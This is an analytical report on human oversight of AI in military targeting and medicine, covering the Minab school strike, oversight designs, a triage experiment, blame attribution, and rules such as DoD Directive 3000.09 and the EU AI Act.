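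The target looked like a school, and this is the best-documented fact about it. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the neighbouring military base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the strike was American. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime, and said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

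Those unnamed officials are the main source for what happened inside the military. By their account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The site went into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

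People then reviewed it at several stages and remained highly confident that it was a military site, according to the New Indian Express. Because the reviewers shared the same evidence, more reviews would have made the staff more confident without making the label more accurate.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams look for different evidence, map the civilians around a target and suggest safer ways to strike. Officials said that cuts had reduced the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, from ten people to one, and that none of these teams reviewed the school. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the mistake.

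#### The disputed role of AI

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence its software was to blame.

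Other sources blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision about the school. The Air Force Times reports that officials had still not answered a central question, whether a human verified the target's accuracy.

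These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on software for a check that the software does not perform. No published evidence shows that an AI chose on its own to attack a school.

It is also unclear whether a slower process would have prevented the strike. The label had been out of date for years before the war, and staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. A smaller list would have given them more time to examine each site, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they would have used that time to order a new photograph. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

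### Overruling a system that was right

An older disaster involving Iran suggests that distrusting a system can also be deadly, so the school in Minab may not be a reason for officers to distrust their systems more. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted their own mistaken judgement. On that account, the passengers would have been safer if the crew had followed the system.

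The opposite happened in 2003, when two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faults in its automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. A general order to trust automated systems might have saved the airliner but could not have prevented the Patriot accidents, while an order to distrust them would have had the reverse effect.

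The cases also differ in how much time there was to check. The crew of a warship that may be under attack has minutes at most to gather new evidence, so they must rely mainly on their system's accuracy and their prior training. The school had stood behind its own walls for almost a decade, and analysts could have corrected its label at any time before the war. The decision to strike quickly did not require them to leave that check until the last few days.

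### Using the time that AI saves

The case for AI in a headquarters is strongest where people are overloaded. In DASH-3, participants forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the other 1,980 could check targets, and the hours saved on drafting a list could be used to compare each entry with a recent photograph. Software could also do some of that checking. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The person said it had already caught some.

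Commanders can instead use the saved time to plan strikes on more targets. Before the attack on Iran, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and planners had to finalise targets in less time. Maven did not set that deadline, but it may have removed a practical limit on how many decisions officers had to make at once. An assault on 1,000 targets in a day would have been much harder to order if staff had needed hours for each part of the list.

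An officer with two minutes to review a target can confirm that the form is complete and the lawyer has signed, but rarely has time to question the evidence. Laboratory studies suggest that hurried people rely more on advice already in front of them. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them find rare exceptions. One such exception is a school on the grounds of an old military compound, which an analyst noticed in 2019.

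Human judgement can also enter the process earlier. Israel has used an AI system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. On that view, the most important human decision was what error rate to accept, which a commander may have had plenty of time to consider.

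But such a decision covers many targets at once, so a commander who accepts 99% confidence for 1,000 targets should expect about ten mistakes, even if the confidence figures are perfectly calibrated. Someone still has to find those ten, which requires evidence that the software did not have. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation tells staff, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator who obeys.

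A military could test how well its reviewers catch targeting errors by adding mislabelled schools and clinics to a target list during an exercise. Organisers could count how many the staff remove when they have two minutes per target and when they have an hour, with and without access to the original images. The published DASH results cover how quickly tools and people produce plans and how many of those plans would work, but not how many bad plans a human reviewer caught.

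## Who has the final say and how the work is divided

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and an operator with ten seconds to cancel an automated launch both have the final say, but the doctor has a much better chance of using it. How much a person's judgement counts depends partly on when the AI's answer appears, which cases reach them and what happens if they do nothing.

### Five arrangements

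| Arrangement | What happens | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The AI recommends, then the person decides | Nothing happens |
| Judgement first | The person commits to an answer, sees the advice, then confirms or changes the answer | The first answer stands |
| Split cases | The AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person | The AI's cases go ahead and the others wait |
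| Veto | The AI acts unless the person stops it | The AI's choice goes ahead |
| Split work | The AI does one part of each case and the person does another | The person's part stays undone |

Military writers describe some of these arrangements by the person's place in a decision "loop". In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) explains that a person in the loop must authorise each use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets, and may have only limited time to veto an attack. When the person is off the loop, the system attacks without human involvement.

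#### Advice before or after a first judgement

Showing the AI's advice first saves time but makes people more likely to follow it, especially when they are in a hurry. Requiring people to make their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce this effect but takes longer, as Swaroop and colleagues found when people worked against a timer.

Requiring people to make a first judgement before they see the AI's advice helps only if they take that judgement seriously. In the GPT-5 trial on kidney disease, clinicians who could revise their answers did worse on the first attempt than those who had only one attempt, perhaps because they saved their effort for after the advice. Everett and colleagues tested physicians who saw the AI's advice either before or after making their own judgement, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The case for requiring a first judgement is therefore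 strongest where people are rushed and the AI is often wrong.

An interface can also delay the AI's advice without asking the clinician to answer first. This demands less of a busy clinician, but nobody can tell afterwards whether they used the wait to think. A recorded first answer leaves evidence, but the record will also show if a doctor wrote the right diagnosis and then switched to the AI's wrong one. Some doctors may refuse good advice to avoid that risk.

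#### Splitting the cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on 80% of cases. The AI is right on 95% of the half it is most confident about and 65% of the rest, while the doctor is right on 84% of that first half and 76% of the rest. If the AI decides the first half and the doctor decides the rest, together they are right on 85.5% of cases, and the doctor reads only half of them.

The weakness is that nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. In 1,000 such cases, the AI would decide 500 alone and get 25 wrong. The doctor's remaining cases would also be the harder ones, so halving their number might not halve the work.

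The Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, tested a more cautious split. The software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those it rated riskiest to two, so a person still read every scan. The trial's lighter workload and higher detection rate are the strongest direct evidence for splitting cases in medicine. They support using AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan, but they don't show that the AI could have cleared the low-risk scans alone.

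A hospital could also vary the AI's role according to the patient's risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an analysis by Dai and Singh that recommends letting AI screen low-risk patients first, to avoid unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, the analysis recommends that a specialist judge first and the AI give a second opinion, to reduce missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, it favours using no AI, contrary to the intuition that advice is most useful when a doctor is unsure.

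Afroogh and colleagues extend the idea to other fields. They propose letting AI handle simple, low-risk tasks alone and having it criticise human decisions on complex, high-risk ones. They did not test this proposal, and it is difficult to put into practice because somebody must estimate a case's risk before anyone has examined it properly. A patient whom the software wrongly classifies as low-risk would get the least human attention.

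#### Acting unless someone objects

*Who is controlling whom?* describes an imagined attack in which a drone carrying a bomb flies towards a sports stadium. A defence system can bring it down with nets, but the bomb will probably explode on the ground. The AI predicts the flight path, compares the population of possible crash sites and chooses one. A human operator can confirm the choice or veto it and pick another site.

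A drone operator supervising an AI has to notice a bad choice, find a better one and act before the drone moves on. If the operator is distracted, the result depends on whether the AI waits for approval or goes ahead unless vetoed. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 choices, 5% of them wrong, and a busy operator overlooks one in ten, right or wrong. The operator misses 95 good choices and 5 bad ones. Requiring approval delays the 95 good actions, while letting the AI go ahead unless vetoed means the 5 bad ones happen without review.

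A veto may suit defence against an incoming missile, where delay can kill, but it is much less suitable for a strike on a building, because the building will still be there if the decision takes an hour.

People also seem to contribute less when they supervise automation. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) had 400 participants pick out signals with the help of automation. Participants tended to influence the outcome less when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it only advised them. This suggests that the same staff would provide a weaker check if their organisation moved them from approving decisions to vetoing them.

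#### Splitting the work within a case

A person and an AI can instead handle different parts of the same case. For example, an AI could extract a patient's test results from old records while a doctor examines the patient and chooses the treatment. An article in Quality Digest argues that such specialisation makes sense when one partner is clearly better at part of the task. The person then needs to know exactly which parts the AI handles. In the Minab case, some personnel reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence, though its maker says that was not its job.

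In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh tested whether knowing how AI partners work helps the person in charge. Participants managed relief for a storm-struck city. One AI suggested where to put food and another where to put a generator. Each also gave the participant a map summarising flooding and no-go areas.

For some participants, the two AIs processed the data differently, so their maps could conflict. For others, the maps always matched but were both wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. Some participants in each group received an explanation of how the maps could go wrong. Participants who understood the AIs accurately made better decisions over time, without working more slowly or reporting a heavier workload. Those who didn't were more vigilant, which suggests that vigilance did little to make up for not knowing where to look for errors.

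#### The division-of-labour result

The October 2026 meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments that divided the work in some way, such as by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks, than in experiments that did not. This is only a correlation, because the researchers compared different experiments and did not assign the same task to divided and undivided teams.

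Tasks that can be split into separate parts may be easier for people and AI to do together. One partner can write parts of a report alone, but deciding whether a shadow on a scan is cancer can't be split this way. Experiments with divided work may also have used better models or more skilled participants, and *AutoAnalysis* cannot separate these explanations.

The result for synergy is especially fragile. It comes from the few experiments that also tested the AI alone, and a Bonferroni correction for just two tests would raise its p-value from 0.031 to 0.062, above the 0.05 threshold for significance. A hospital could treat the finding as a reason to try dividing the work, but it would still need to compare the new arrangement with the old one on its own cases.

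### An experiment on scarce hospital beds

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these designs in an experiment on rationing hospital beds in a pandemic, conducted at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The researchers wanted to measure meaningful human control, which means that people's judgement really determines what a system does. In an influential definition by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the situation. A person can in principle have such control without approving every action, for example by setting good rules in advance.

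The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would run out of beds. Twenty-one participants without medical training played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Patients kept arriving, and some could die while they waited. Participants first did the task alone, then in three designs with an AI agent, in random order:

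| Design | The agent's part | The participant's part |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives statistics on earlier patients and a recommendation | Decides every case |
| Split cases | Decides the patients it receives, and can hand back difficult ones | Assigns patients to the agent and decides the others |
| Instructions in advance | Decides every case | States personal values before the session |

In the split design, the agent alerted the participant when a lack of beds made it assign a lower level of care than it otherwise would have. It also handed back patients whose overall triage scores were nearly equal. The design thus sent people the cases most likely to involve a moral choice.

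#### Three measures of control

| Kind of control | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ratings of felt control, and contentment with four of the decisions shown again afterwards | No significant difference between designs |
| Normative | Share of decisions that fitted ethical guidelines, as judged by a medical expert | Highest with split cases, then advice; the agent alone did no better than unaided people |
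| Moral | Match between decisions and the participant's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession | Close to zero in every design |

More of the simulated patients also survived when a person got advice from the agent or split the cases with it than when the agent decided everything. Statistical tests suggest that advice saved the most patients, although splitting the cases led to the best compliance with the guidelines. Following the guidelines for each patient and saving the most people may therefore require slightly different designs.

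The comparison between the agent alone and the other designs reflects how this particular agent worked as much as it reflects autonomy. The agent scored each patient from 1 to 3 for the severity of symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and social factors. A score of at least 3 meant intensive care, and at least 2 meant a ward bed. A patient who scored 3 for severity but had any negative adjustment would therefore miss intensive care even when a bed was free.

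In the paper's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent sends him home. The rule also could not save a bed for a sicker patient who might arrive later, as some participants seem to have done. A better program might have closed the gap.

Participants in the third design made none of the decisions during the session, yet they did not report feeling significantly less in control. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference. Still, it would be unwise to treat an operator's feeling of control as proof of actual control. Participants did report less moral strain when the agent decided, and several said they felt less involved. In a related study with medical experts, participants tended to distance themselves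 from the agent's decisions despite instructions to stay critical.

Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with guidelines is also an imperfect measure. Someone who copies good advice without thinking would score well without having any control. The expert, an experienced ambulance nurse, also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left, so a participant who sensibly saved the last intensive-care bed could lose marks.

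The moral measure failed, which the researchers attribute mainly to their method of simply asking people about their values. Another result supports that view. The agent that decided alone used those stated values in its calculations, yet its decisions also scored about zero. If the measure can't detect values in a program that applies them, it is unlikely to detect them in a person.

Some of the improvement with AI may also reflect practice, because everyone worked unaided first. The three AI designs came in random order, which makes comparisons between them fairer. The most credible finding is therefore that this agent did worse alone than when people made at least some of the decisions.

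### How responsibility changes what people do

A person who expects blame for a bad result can follow the AI to have cover, or refuse its advice to keep control. Which is safer depends on how others would treat the two possible mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question. Let q be the chance that the AI is right, f the blame for following wrong advice and r the blame for refusing right advice. The doctor can expect less blame by following the AI when:

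q > f / (f + r)

If following wrong advice and refusing right advice bring equal blame, a doctor who wants to minimise blame should follow the AI when it is more likely than not to be right. If refusing right advice brings three times as much blame, the threshold falls to 25%, so the doctor would follow advice that is probably wrong. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 75%, and the doctor would refuse much advice that is probably right.

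Doctors can face malpractice liability whether they follow or reject an AI's advice. In many countries, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided. If the doctor ignored a warning from the AI, the patient's lawyer can use the dated record to show what the doctor could have known. But a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation usually cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, since using it competently is part of the job. As AI becomes routine, courts may expect doctors to consult it, which would increase the legal risk of rejecting its advice.

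Employers can influence how readily staff overrule an AI. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. Healthcare staff treated evaluating and overruling the AI as part of their professional work. In some management systems, the employer expected people to follow the AI's output and justify any departure from it. Staff may formally make the decision in both settings, but over-reliance is easier in the second because they can agree with one click and must explain any disagreement.

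#### Evidence that people want to share the blame

*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) offers an explanation for algorithm aversion based on responsibility rather than accuracy. Its 806 participants chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser for medical and financial decisions. They saw the human as more responsible, which influenced their preference for a human. When the researchers made it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser, this changed how responsible the human seemed but not how responsible the algorithm seemed. People who want to share responsibility for a mistake may therefore prefer a human adviser even when the software is equally good.

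An AI adviser may absorb almost as much blame as a human one. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility shifts to an adviser when someone follows selfish advice. The average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, a statistically significant but tiny difference. If a court or an employer reacted similarly, a doctor would gain little extra protection by asking a colleague instead of a chatbot, although the colleague could appear before an inquiry and explain the advice.

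The AI's formal role seems to matter more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, about 300 people judged a legal decision in which the AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 4.4 and then 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The fall is partly reasonable, because the scenarios described how much authority the human had.

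Calling an AI an employee can affect how people review work, even when it doesn't change who is in charge. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports research by Emma Wiles in which managers reviewed documents. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, the managers caught fewer mistakes and were 44% more likely to send work for further review instead of checking it themselves. The extra review doesn't help if the next reviewer assumes that the manager has already checked the work.

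#### Evidence that people take or keep responsibility

Some managers react in the opposite way. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński found that managers felt more responsible for ethically doubtful marketing decisions when they worked with AI than when they worked with people. A person cannot easily share guilt with a program. The university's *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* adds that the difference disappeared when the decision broke no ethical norm.

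In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), software developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI carry it out. Accountability did not clearly predict whether they would let the AI's decisions stand unless they chose to veto them. Their sense of professional identity and the demands of the task mattered more for that choice. One participant wanted experienced professionals to keep the final decision when the risk was high.

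These findings are compatible because people can feel responsible for a decision without checking it carefully. A manager may miss a mistake in an AI's recommendation and still feel guilty about it afterward. Only the experiments by Wiles and by Saad and Meyer measured how people did the work, and in both, people contributed less when the AI had a more active role. None of these studies put anyone at risk of a real lawsuit or court martial, so they can't show which reaction would be stronger under that pressure.

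### What the rules require

The US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. This requirement governs how a weapon is designed and used, but does not say that a person must approve each shot. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a deeper problem, the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

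A Senate committee tried to make the standard more concrete in June 2026. Its draft defence bill would require systems to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not ban it from nuclear targeting. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies.

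US military doctrine is moving towards human supervision of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles approved in April 2026. The principles describe an expected shift from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be accurate, since the reply is about current practice and the doctrine is about the future. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

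The directive has a gap for software that recommends targets. Such software is not itself a weapon, but it can determine which buildings a commander considers. Military Times reports that witnesses raised this concern at a congressional hearing in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage and many medical devices, but the Act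 exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

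Article 14 addresses the right problem but cannot ensure that an overseer solves it. A hospital can train staff about automation bias and provide a stop button, yet still give them too little time or information to know when to press it. Some oversight rules can also be waived. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of high-impact AI and forbids arrests based solely on AI output. The department's revised policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, as long as the waiver complies with the law and government-wide policy.

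### Does a final human say improve decisions?

The best argument for giving humans the final say is that they can notice things nobody thought to give the software. The September hearing opened with an example from 2004, when Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system looking for armed men in a vehicle might well have classified them as a threat.

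However, Ellison was present and had his own evidence, while a person who sees only the AI's summary has nothing comparable to add. Bode warns that a human at the end of such a process may appear to be in control without affecting the decision. Rules that focus on the last step also draw attention away from earlier steps, such as preparing the data.

A human reviewer can correct many of an AI's mistakes and still lower overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes (40%) but wrongly overrules 30 of its 950 right answers (about 3%), so 940 cases end up right. With an AI this accurate, review raises accuracy only if the share of mistakes corrected is more than 19 times the share of right answers overruled.

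Accuracy may be the wrong target when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If the 20 corrections each prevented a strike on a school, and the 30 wrong refusals each delayed a legitimate strike by a day, most people would want to keep the reviewer. A human veto over irreversible acts can therefore be worth keeping even if it lowers overall accuracy. This argument is weaker in medicine, where refusing a correct recommendation can leave a patient untreated.

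Software can also protect people by limiting their choices, but this leaves less room for the judgement they are there to provide. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers systems that block actions an AI has classified as unsafe. If the AI is right, an overseer with fewer options makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But if only one option remains, the overseer can hardly be responsible for choosing it.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the resulting unfairness a "moral crumple zone". A front-line worker can absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found a mild form of this among journalists. Six interviewees held a human author or editor responsible for AI mistakes. Yet staff often lacked the time and resources to verify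 everything, and one pointed out that a publisher couldn't hire thousands of people to double-check its output.

Holding a specific person responsible is still useful. A named doctor or commander can explain a decision to a family or a court, and knowing they might have to may make them more careful. Unlike a program, they can also lose their licence or go to prison. But blaming the last person to approve a decision is fair only if that person had the time, independent information and authority to reject it. If managers withheld these, they are largely responsible.

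Commanders also set limits before any individual decision is made. At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, noted that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people chose. An investigator would need to know who set that level, what the AI recommended and what the final approver could see. The Pentagon does not have to disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International asked Congress to require this disclosure.

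## Whether results from creative and low-stakes tasks carry over

Much of the evidence on how people work with AI comes from low-stakes experiments in which participants wrote advertisements, invented film plots or judged hotel reviews. Experiments with real stakes are rare, so hospitals and armed forces need to know which of the low-stakes findings apply to their work.

### The argument against transfer

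A sceptic could give five reasons why results from creative work say little about high-stakes work:

1. Creative work tolerates bad drafts, because a writer can throw them away.
2. People judge creative work by its best or average output, whereas one disastrous decision can outweigh many good ones.
3. Its makers can revise it.
4. It has no single right answer.
5. Researchers usually study it with non-experts who bear no cost for a poor result.

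Someone using AI for creative work can keep the best draft and discard the rest, but in high-stakes work people have to live with every decision. If each slogan an AI writes has a 10% chance of being excellent, a copywriter who asks for ten independent slogans has a 65% chance of getting at least one excellent one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each dose an AI recommends has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a ward follows the advice for ten patients, the same calculation gives a 65% chance that at least one patient gets a dangerous dose.

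### Teams that made advertisements and ideas

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement. Participants earned $9 and had a chance to win a $100 prize for making many good advertisements.

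People working with AI submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people working in human pairs. The totals imply that a human pair still submitted more altogether, about 7.7 (3.8 each) compared with about 5.8 for a person with AI. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down.

Independent raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the images 0.14 points lower. The AI-assisted advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times. Click rates, cost per click and reading time did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. The results are compatible with click rates anywhere from about 6% lower to 4% higher with AI.

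This experiment didn't test people or the AI working alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy. Ju and Aral doubt that their findings apply to decisions where errors are serious and irreversible, or to tasks that need deep expertise.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 pairs of people with pairs of GPT-4 agents and with GPT-4 working alone. The tasks were to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive staff parties and find ways for society to save water. In one arrangement, one agent proposed an idea and the other criticised and scored it. They repeated this until the score reached 10 out of 10, which took about four exchanges. In another, both agents proposed and criticised.

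Trained judges rated 1,212 ideas. The AI pairs beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks, but their lead in usefulness was less consistent. Both kinds of AI pair scored higher on usefulness for ideas about saving water, but neither scored significantly higher than the human pairs for ideas about staff parties.

Usefulness is the closest of these ratings to what a doctor or commander needs, but it is still only a judge's opinion of an idea that nobody carried out. The experiment also included no human-AI teams, so it shows that GPT-4 was good at this kind of task, but not how well people would have worked with it.

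### How well the reasons hold up

Bad drafts did little harm in both studies, but high-stakes work has drafts too. An Air Force planner can discard an AI's bad battle plan just as a copywriter discards a bad slogan, provided that the planner notices the problem before the aircraft take off. Although anyone can see that a slogan is dull, it takes expertise to see that a plan relies on the wrong sensor for the weather.

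Ju and Aral averaged the ratings of all the advertisements, and the judges in the other study rated one final idea from each session, so neither study measured creative work by its best output. The sceptic is right that a copywriter and a surgeon need different things from an AI, but studies of both creative work and decisions have mostly measured average performance.

Within each field, people can revise some results but not others. A medical team can reconsider a treatment plan every morning, while an advertiser can't recover the money spent on a failed campaign. A finding from creative work that people can revise may therefore apply better to long-term treatment than to a missile launch.

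Medicine also has questions with several good answers, such as the management decisions in the second trial by Goh and colleagues. Such tasks can still be dangerous, because some wrong answers can be fatal.

The complaint about non-experts is fair, but it also applies to most research on decisions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI, and only 52 mentioned a bonus of any kind. Some studies charged for mistakes. One paid 5 cents for a right prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Such penalties are usually tiny, and they fall on the participant instead of a patient.

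The argument against applying results from creative tasks to high-stakes work is strongest for tasks in which people can neither recognise a mistake in time nor undo it afterwards. Only some high-stakes tasks are like this, so a study's use of a creative task is not enough reason to dismiss it.

### Decision tasks and creation tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis directly compared decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number, with creation tasks, in which they gave an open-ended response.

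| | Decision tasks | Creation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 336 | 34 |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Combination compared with the AI alone | 0.22 | 1.07 |

Human-AI combinations did relatively better on creation tasks, and the difference in synergy between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006). But the gain on creation tasks could itself be due to chance, so the data don't show that combinations reliably outperform both the human alone and the AI alone on these tasks. Creation tasks also supplied only 9% of the effect sizes.

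People can also do worse with AI than without it on creation tasks. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people edited an AI's summaries of online posts, and the edited summaries were rated 5.5 out of 7. Summaries that people wrote themselves were rated 5.8, and the AI's unedited summaries were rated 4.7. The editors may have kept too much of a mediocre draft.

The last two rows of the table suggest that some or all of the difference could come from whether people or the AI were better at the task, rather than from creativity. On creation tasks, the combination beat the AI by much more than it beat people, so people were probably the stronger partner, whereas the AI was probably stronger on decision tasks. Combinations generally did better when people were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed task type and relative competence separately, so we can't tell from their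 results how much each contributed.

The estimate for synergy also varied a great deal by type of decision. It was −0.53 for yes-or-no answers, −0.81 for numerical ones, and 0.11 for choices among several categories. The last figure is close to the result for creation tasks.

#### What the newer studies add

The 2026 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, does not clearly replicate the difference in synergy between creation and decision tasks. It links greater synergy to dividing the labour, but does not mention a difference between the two types of task. It could have missed a real difference, since only 54 experiments tested the AI alone.

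It does report that people and generative AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, but AI was clearly better on decision tasks. So in the newer studies too, the type of task is linked to how well people perform relative to AI. If a later update finds more synergy on creation tasks, that may be because people and AI were more evenly matched, since equal partners have the most to gain from each other. People also seem to have lost the lead they had on creation tasks in the older studies, so the 2024 result may not hold for current AI even in creative work.

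#### Why neither result isolates stakes

The 2024 categories depend on the form of the answer, not on how serious a mistake would be. Deciding whether a hotel review is fake and deciding whether a scan shows cancer both count as decisions, while writing a treatment plan for a cancer patient would count as creation. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare studies by their stakes, and *AutoAnalysis* reports no such comparison either.

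Many of the decision tasks were about hotel reviews and photographs of birds, so the losses on those tasks are not evidence that high stakes make people work badly with AI. The gains on creation tasks do not show that low stakes help, because those tasks also differed in how good the AI was.

### When a better average is a worse result

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 decisions with and without AI. A minor error, such as an unnecessary blood test, causes 1 unit of harm. A severe error, such as sending home a patient having a heart attack, causes 100.

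| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 100 | 60 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Total loss | 100 + 200 = 300 | 60 + 300 = 360 |

The AI prevents 40 minor errors and adds one severe error. Accuracy rises by almost four percentage points, yet the clinic does 20% more harm. The AI would reduce total harm only if a severe error were less than 40 times as bad as a minor one. An advertising agency might easily meet that condition. If its worst mistake does only 5 units of harm, its total harm falls from 110 units to 75.

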